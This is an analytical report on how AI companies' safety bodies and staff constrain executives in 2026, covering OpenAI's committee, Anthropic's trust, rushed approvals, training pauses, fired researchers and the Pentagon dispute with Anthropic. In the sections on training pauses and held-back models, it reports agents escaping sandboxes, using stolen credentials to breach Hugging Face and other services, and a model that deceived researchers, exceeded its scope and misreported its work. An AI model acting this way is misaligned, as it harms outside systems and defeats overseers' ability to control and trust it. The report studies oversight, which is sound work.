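The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows where the committee's oversight could fail. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber test on 27 June but advised that the company did not have to stop the test. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain noted that it is unknown whether anybody told the committee about these events before the attack, or whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract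 with the Pentagon. A test of an unreleased model may never appear in a briefing about major releases. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

### Has the committee stopped anything?

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did try to in 2023, which partly answers his criticism. Kolter could have answered it more fully, but he declined to say whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*.

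Kolter testified at the Musk trial in 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best evidence so far that the committee affects what OpenAI does. The informal delays may be stronger evidence than the formal ones. When the Safety Advisory Group asks for more tests, executives may decide without the group, but Kolter's account suggests that a launch does wait while the committee gets its answers. But he did not say which models the two requests concerned, how long the delays lasted, or what executives would otherwise have done, so executives may have accepted the delays only because they caused little inconvenience.

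OpenAI's best-known decision to hold back a model concerned GPT‑6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in September 2026 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision, so the case doesn't settle whether a committee can stop a chief executive.

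Paul Christiano, a more independent member, joined the SSC that same month. The attorneys general had given the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a year to find a second director with no seat on the company's board, and it appointed him. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government, so he is well placed to recognise a weak safety argument, which partly makes up for the lack of staff. But if the three members who sit on both boards have stayed, they can still outvote Kolter and Christiano.

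OpenAI may go public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would remain in force afterward.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic went public in mid-November 2026, and its prospectus describes how it has tried to preserve a public mission after listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Directors it had chosen already made up a majority of the board by July 2026.

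The trust cannot directly stop a model's release. If the trustees thought that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was about to release something dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with others who would. The new directors would then have to order a delay or dismiss him. This would take time, so a launch planned for the following week would probably go ahead. The trust is better suited to influencing who sits on the board and, eventually, who runs the company. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can halt a release but cannot remove anyone by itself.

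The prospectus also gives the seven co-founders a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. Their jointly owned company holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of those votes however many shares the public buys. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four founders can settle any ordinary shareholder vote. The seven include Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and board chair.

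Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its public purpose. Public shareholders who wanted faster releases could not take over the board, because the trust elects most of it and the founders outvote them on nearly everything else. An ordinary listed company has much less protection if it decides to give up revenue for safety.

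Critics mostly object that the trust only weakly constrains the founders, which is a separate issue from whether it offers protection from shareholders. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on a narrow set of issues. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

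If he is right, Amodei's co-founders and the staff would decide the outcome of a serious conflict between Amodei and the trustees. Staff also decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023, by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff would have formal votes as well, which they could use without resigning. The staff's power would help the trustees if employees thought the chief executive was being reckless, but hurt them if employees saw the trustees as outsiders endangering a company they believed in, which is roughly how most of OpenAI's staff reacted to their board.

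*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) objects to the trust's secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, and outsiders barely understand the shareholders' powers to override it. Trustees serve terms of only one year, which may make them less willing to risk a conflict, though this depends on who reappoints them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that trustees would choose their own successors. That is an advantage over OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership can remove at will.

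The trust's position should become stronger as founders leave. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares lapse. The chief executive would then no longer have the support of a founders' block. Until then, the trust has the least power over the people who run Anthropic now.

Two weeks after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that the shares rose more than 10% that day, recovering from a fall the week before. So Anthropic can still slow down as a listed company when its chief executive wants to, but there is no recorded case of the trust making him do so.

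### Google's councils and Meta's Oversight Board

Companies have dissolved oversight bodies or refused to create them. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on AI ethics. Employees objected to some of the members, above all the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, and more than 2,000 signed a petition against her. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. The council had only an advisory role, and nothing prevented Google from closing it.

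When Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, but Google never said publicly who sat on it. DeepMind later set up a panel of outside reviewers for its health business. The panel published critical reports and ended after Google absorbed that business. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. In each case, the parent company could withdraw any independence it had granted. OpenAI would find it harder to withdraw the independence of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because California would have to agree.

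Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer. It reviews Meta's decisions to leave up or take down posts on its social networks. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but Meta only has to respond to its policy advice, not follow it. Yoshino and Lemos, who are members, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta has adopted roughly 75% in whole or in part. That figure comes from the board itself and presumably includes some changes that Meta was happy to make anyway.

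Restoring one post has almost no effect on Meta, beyond perhaps some embarrassment. A new policy can affect billions of posts and a good deal of revenue, and Meta kept the right to refuse policy changes. Releasing a frontier model is much more like changing a policy than restoring a post, so Meta's example gives little reason to expect a company to volunteer a binding veto over its launches. OpenAI accepted something close to such a veto in 2025, when it needed two attorneys general not to oppose a restructuring it badly wanted.

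## What has happened when safety staff and executives disagreed?

Most of what outsiders know about disagreements between safety staff and executives comes from the people who lost them. Companies announce pauses and delays but seldom say who had wanted them and who hadn't. A company's statements are fairly reliable about dates and about facts that embarrass it, but much less reliable about its motives. Named witnesses can be mistaken or resentful, but others can check their claims, and witnesses risk more when they speak under oath. Unnamed sources may have been closest to the decision, but readers can't tell how close they were or what they hoped to gain.

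### Approvals that companies skipped or hurried

Before OpenAI had a *Preparedness Framework*, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board was supposed to review new models for serious risks before the public used them. In 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of the then-unreleased GPT-4.

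Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. His secondhand account would be weak evidence on its own. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had run a small test with an early version and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. Companies rarely withdraw denials, so this is probably the best-supported case of a skipped approval.

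Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that nobody had told OpenAI's directors about the missing approval. The independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them after a board meeting. Microsoft ran the model on its own computers and wanted it for its own product, so the only constraint on it was its agreement to ask the safety board first, which it didn't do.

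A year later, according to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's clearance. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three contentious features of GPT-4, but when the director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

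Both accounts come largely from people who took part in dismissing Altman in November 2023 or supplied material for it, and he may have misunderstood his lawyers. But a wrong statement about an approval, even an honest one, can have the same effect as overruling the reviewers, because colleagues who believe the reviewers have already agreed or have no say may proceed without their approval.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after publishing its first framework. That July, the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed employees, reported that staff had to complete the framework's tests in about a week and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff, so the two sides largely agree that the process was rushed. The tests did take place, and reviewers apparently did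 not withhold approval. But executives had chosen the launch date, which left reviewers little time to find a reason to refuse it.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cyber abilities under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out safeguards that the framework required at that level to guard against the model deceiving people or hiding what it could do. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a High cyber model that could also work by itself for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability and that the company's Safety Advisory Group shared this judgment.

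If that is right, staff and executives agreed, and executives did not override staff by releasing the model. The critics' complaint is then that reviewers and executives both read an unclear rule in the way that allowed the launch. The framework and OpenAI's safety report on the model are public, so the facts are better established here than in the older cases. But readers who accept these facts can still disagree about what the rule required.

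### OpenAI's training pauses

Decisions to stop began to appear in the public record in 2026, several of them after the breach of Hugging Face. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for information they needed for a task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They also exploited a previously unknown flaw in those servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

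In response, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research jobs where they could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and expanded its monitoring. When it announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research".

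Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributed the August pause to the breach and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the company's changes to the same two factors. The evidence about Astra came from the company's own tests, so safety staff deserve some of the credit for the pause.

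But the breach explains the decision to stop at least as well. Before the attack, OpenAI's responders had noticed suspicious activity in the same test and advised that the company could continue. Executives therefore stopped after their agents had broken into another company, not because somebody had warned them. By then, even an executive with little interest in safety would have wanted to avoid a second break-in and the lawsuits and investigations that might follow.

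OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing. That date is probably an error, since other reports give 20 September, which fits the length of the pause.

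During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped from their sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running untrusted software), moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with one another across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the faults the agents had used and barred internet access during frontier training. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that test AI systems and their safeguards, found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

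The ban on internet access made training stricter after the September pause, which suggests that the pause had some effect. However, the company did not announce the restart until 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, so outsiders who thought the repairs inadequate could not object beforehand.

OpenAI presented both pauses as decisions of the company, and it is unclear who proposed them or whether any executive argued for carrying on.

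Anthropic also slowed some of its training that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that these temporary changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Executives who can pause training at will can also resume it over a safety team's objections. Anthropic's executives and safety staff may have had little to disagree about, since the company said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had recently signed the same letter, which called for more coordination on the pace of development.

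### Models held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest candidate for a release that safety staff stopped. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 and expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a *New York Times* report that the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards.

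OpenAI then confirmed the main points. It said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). KTVU attributes the halt to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. The company planned a launch, its staff reported an adverse finding, and the launch didn't happen. None of the other cases follows that order so closely.

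The finding may have mattered less than this suggests. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is dangerous, but also a poor product, especially for the businesses OpenAI wants as customers. A product manager with no safety duties might have held it back. The timing was also bad for a release. News of the cancellation came on 28 September, during the second training pause and about two months after the company admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. If GPT-6.1 Astra had then done something similar in a customer's systems, the press would have treated it as a scandal.

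Informing executives is different from stopping them. OpenAI's leaders may have read the test results and no longer wanted to launch, so nobody had to refuse. If so, the staff had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because they knew something the executives didn't. This kind of authority presumably prevents many bad releases, but it would not stop an executive who understood the results and wanted to launch anyway.

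The cancellation delayed OpenAI by only two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October it had planned to release GPT-6.1. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg reported that the company had scrapped the earlier model to establish stronger safeguards, and that the new one followed users' directions more closely when it made slides, documents and spreadsheets. If OpenAI published the tests that GPT-6.1 failed and its successor's scores on them, outsiders could judge whether the company had fixed the fault or only become more willing to accept it.

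Anthropic's longest known delay came earlier in the year. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei gave this account in October while defending the company against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, and wrote that this one had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

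As a chief executive answering a critic, Amodei is not a neutral source, although others can check the dates, and four months is a long delay by the industry's standards. He describes the delay as the company's choice, made under his leadership and in line with his strategy. His account is evidence of what he was willing to give up, but it doesn't show what would have happened if he had wanted to release the models in March and his safety staff had said no.

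The same difficulty affects the six-week delay Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and he said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Smaller research projects continued. The company moved technical staff to security and safety work and began building computing systems that would better protect its model weights from theft. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

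Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that he called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If we take him at his word, this is the best example of a company slowing down before anything went wrong. It is also the clearest example of a chief executive who wanted to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, argues against stopping AI development altogether because Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Whether Anthropic stops would therefore depend on what its leaders believe.

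Publicity may have contributed to the delay. Amodei had called for a slower industry in September, and he would have looked inconsistent if his own company had kept to its schedule. A few weeks before the announcement, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with the help of AI. Amodei was also arguing for legislation, which is easier to do after accepting a delay oneself. These reasons don't make the delay less useful, but each could have moved him without any refusal from his staff.

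Two other measures in the same announcement bear more directly on safety approvals. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met the standards it considered necessary for more capable systems. Anthropic also limited the internal use of one model while testing continued. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays". Someone evidently checked a model against a standard and found that it fell short, which is what a safety approval is for. But it is unclear who made that finding, which models failed, and whether anyone senior had wanted to release them.

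The announcement also suggests how limited a voluntary measure can be when competitors don't adopt it. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, so that researchers have time to examine it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which he said it might lengthen. That prevents a new model from being used on its successor immediately, but is probably too short for the examination he proposed.

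### What happened to those who objected

On 1 October 2026, the day it resumed frontier training, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. There is no evidence that the two events were connected. All three had played an important part in investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI had brought in METR to help with the investigation, and Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

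The three researchers had been arguing with OpenAI about how its models reason. Since late 2024, the company has built models that write out their working before they answer, called a chain of thought. Staff can read this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes how the three had warned inside the company about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. The argument was about design, well before any decision to release, but it affects approvals directly because reviewers who can't read a model's reasoning know less about the model and have less to tell an executive.

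In September a news article described such a design in Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that the company suspected the three of passing details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set the messaging app Signal to delete messages automatically. About a week later, the company called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

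Korbak says OpenAI told him, only in conversation, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, and that it would not say what he had done or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the company fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They asked the company to keep its models open to monitoring and to protect discussion of safety concerns. They added that Balesni had removed sensitive details from his material before sharing it.

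OpenAI replied the next day. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. The statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also said OpenAI had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns and that it agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor frontier models. The company has since referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

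Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce the rule more eagerly against someone it finds troublesome. In OpenAI's favour, model designs are among the industry's most valuable secrets. Anthropic gives METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, but its employees are not supposed to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI also had recent reason to worry about espionage, after the arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings there.

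The lack of written reasons counts against OpenAI. It could have told the three which disclosures it objected to, even though it need not tell the public. Korbak's case is especially odd because his work required him to talk to an outside organisation, and OpenAI then faulted how he did it, apparently without identifying a single conversation. Outsiders cannot decide who is right on present evidence, which consists of statements by named people and the company's denial, with no documents from either side.

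Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but METR's access has continued so far. Later in October, the company said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI and assessed its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

The effect on the staff who remain may matter more than the merits of the three cases. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. Even if OpenAI's account is correct in every detail, other employees still don't know which conversations crossed the line, so cautious ones will avoid any that might. Safety reviewers who avoid outside experts will probably miss things. They may also raise fewer objections, in which case the company's record of approvals would show less disagreement.

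In a similar earlier dispute, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. When a confidentiality rule has unclear limits, executives can use it to get rid of a critic, and an employee who was careless with secrets can present the dismissal as retaliation. A written finding that a body outside management could review would make both harder. The three researchers who wrote the letter addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, which was best placed to conduct such a review, but it is unclear whether the committee looked into their case.

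The reasons for OpenAI's reported break-up of its Preparedness team in late July are similarly open to dispute. Executives may have wanted to get rid of a separate team with the standing to object. Or they may have concluded, within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, that specialists would notice more if they worked inside the teams that ran the models. The second explanation is reasonable, given how long the warning signs went unheeded. There is no public information on whether the team had recently opposed something executives wanted, which one would need to know to decide between the two explanations.

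### Counting the refusals

For each release and training run described above, the table shows whether a refusal constrained executives by changing what they would otherwise have done. It leaves out the government's suspension of Claude Fable 5, which came from outside the company.

| Case | What happened | Best evidence | Did those in charge want to go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft skipped the safety board's review | Microsoft's admission | Yes |
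| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman and the company's lawyer gave different accounts of whether it needed clearance | Accounts of former insiders, through a newspaper | Apparently |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI launched after about a week of tests | Unnamed employees; OpenAI conceded the strain | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI launched without safeguards that critics say it owed | OpenAI's published documents | Yes |
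| Mythos-class models, February to June 2026 | General release waited about four months | Amodei's own statement | Probably not |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Training stopped for two weeks, then for 11 days | OpenAI's statements | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the launch | OpenAI's statement; unnamed sources | Yes, before the tests |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Pretraining moved by at least six weeks; some releases waited | Amodei's essay | No |

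None of these cases clearly shows executives who wanted to go ahead giving way to a refusal by safety staff. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. The staff's findings probably changed that decision, though executives may not have resisted it. In the first four cases, the people in charge wanted to go ahead and did, but these cases don't show them overriding a refusal. The reviewers agreed, had no chance to refuse, or had too little time to find a reason to.

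The count is weaker evidence than it seems that executives usually overrule safety staff, because of how these cases became public. Staff who lose an argument may resign and talk to reporters, while those who win have good reason to keep quiet, since they still work with the executives who gave way. To take credit for listening, a company would have to admit that its leaders had wanted to release something its own experts thought unsafe. Even if safety staff won half of their arguments, outsiders would probably see a list much like this one.

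Not every pause should count as a failure of the test, either. The delays at Anthropic and the cancellation at OpenAI kept models from customers, and the danger to the public is the same whether an executive was forced to wait or chose to. The distinction matters when the executive changes his mind or someone else takes the job. Employees can learn a good deal about Amodei from Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos, but very little about what they could do under a successor who disagreed with him.

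The best evidence of refusals that changed a decision may not be in the table. Zico Kolter testified under oath in the spring of 2026 that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay. Given that date, neither request can have concerned GPT-6.1 Astra. If executives had set launch dates for the two models in question and moved them against their own wishes, there would be two solid cases instead of one probable case. OpenAI could settle this by naming the models and their planned launch dates. Both decisions are at least several months old, so it is hard to see what harm that would do.

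## What happened when the Pentagon rejected a developer's limits?

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions on how the US Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) could use its model, Claude. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the restrictions himself, so the dispute tests only whether a government client will accept a developer's limits, not whether internal approvals constrain executives.

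The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts, most of them undisputed, before ruling largely in Anthropic's favour.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

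Anthropic's usage policy gave military users more freedom than the public, allowing them, for example, to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply. It couldn't see the military's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov recorded for each one.

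In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy by instructing the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. After that, his negotiators could hardly grant Anthropic an exception without going back to him.

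US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro the same month. Al Jazeera reported that they had used Claude in the operation, according to the Romanian daily Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon later complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. It is unclear whether this was the Maduro operation, or whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

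Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

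Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the designation implied Claude was a danger to national security, while invoking the Act implied Claude was essential to it.

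Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

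Afterwards, on 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum setting out the risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received Hegseth's letter the same day.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It could challenge the first in a federal trial court. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

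| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California (No. 26-cv-01996) | D.C. Circuit (No. 26-1049) |
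| Early ruling | Injunction against the government, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the exclusion, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by 2 to 1, 25 September |

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the first law. Congress passed that law in 2010 to protect military systems from hostile actors, and a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. The law requires the Secretary to decide that no less drastic measure is reasonably available, but the court found no evidence of which measures, if any, the Pentagon had considered. The law also did not let Hegseth order defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

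Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a hearing before acting. She rejected only a few of Anthropic's claims, including one that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. In her earlier injunction, she had made clear that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch to another supplier.

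The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the 19 May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026). The three judges later split the same way.

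### Why training a model counted as manipulating it

Anthropic's most important argument in Washington was that the second law, like the first, covers only people who mean harm. Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed. According to National Law Review, a legal news site, he reasoned that the law covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design, integrity or operation. In his view, Anthropic had changed Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, and so had manipulated it in the plain meaning of the word. He also reasoned that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, and that Congress was concerned with what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason.

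The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. But the first law requires an adversary, and its word "subvert" suggests hostility more clearly than "manipulate" does. On this reading, the two rulings don't contradict each other about the statutes, because one statute can cover conduct that the other doesn't.

The government had needed this reading since it dropped its original theory, set out in Michael's memorandum, that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic had produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the military has it. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit then relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude, its theoretical ability to push updates, and past cases in which Claude had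 supposedly refused government requests.

Henderson argued in dissent that the majority's reading left most of the law's definition with no effect. When a list of specific acts ends in a general phrase, courts often limit the phrase to acts of the same kind. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would have limited it to deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

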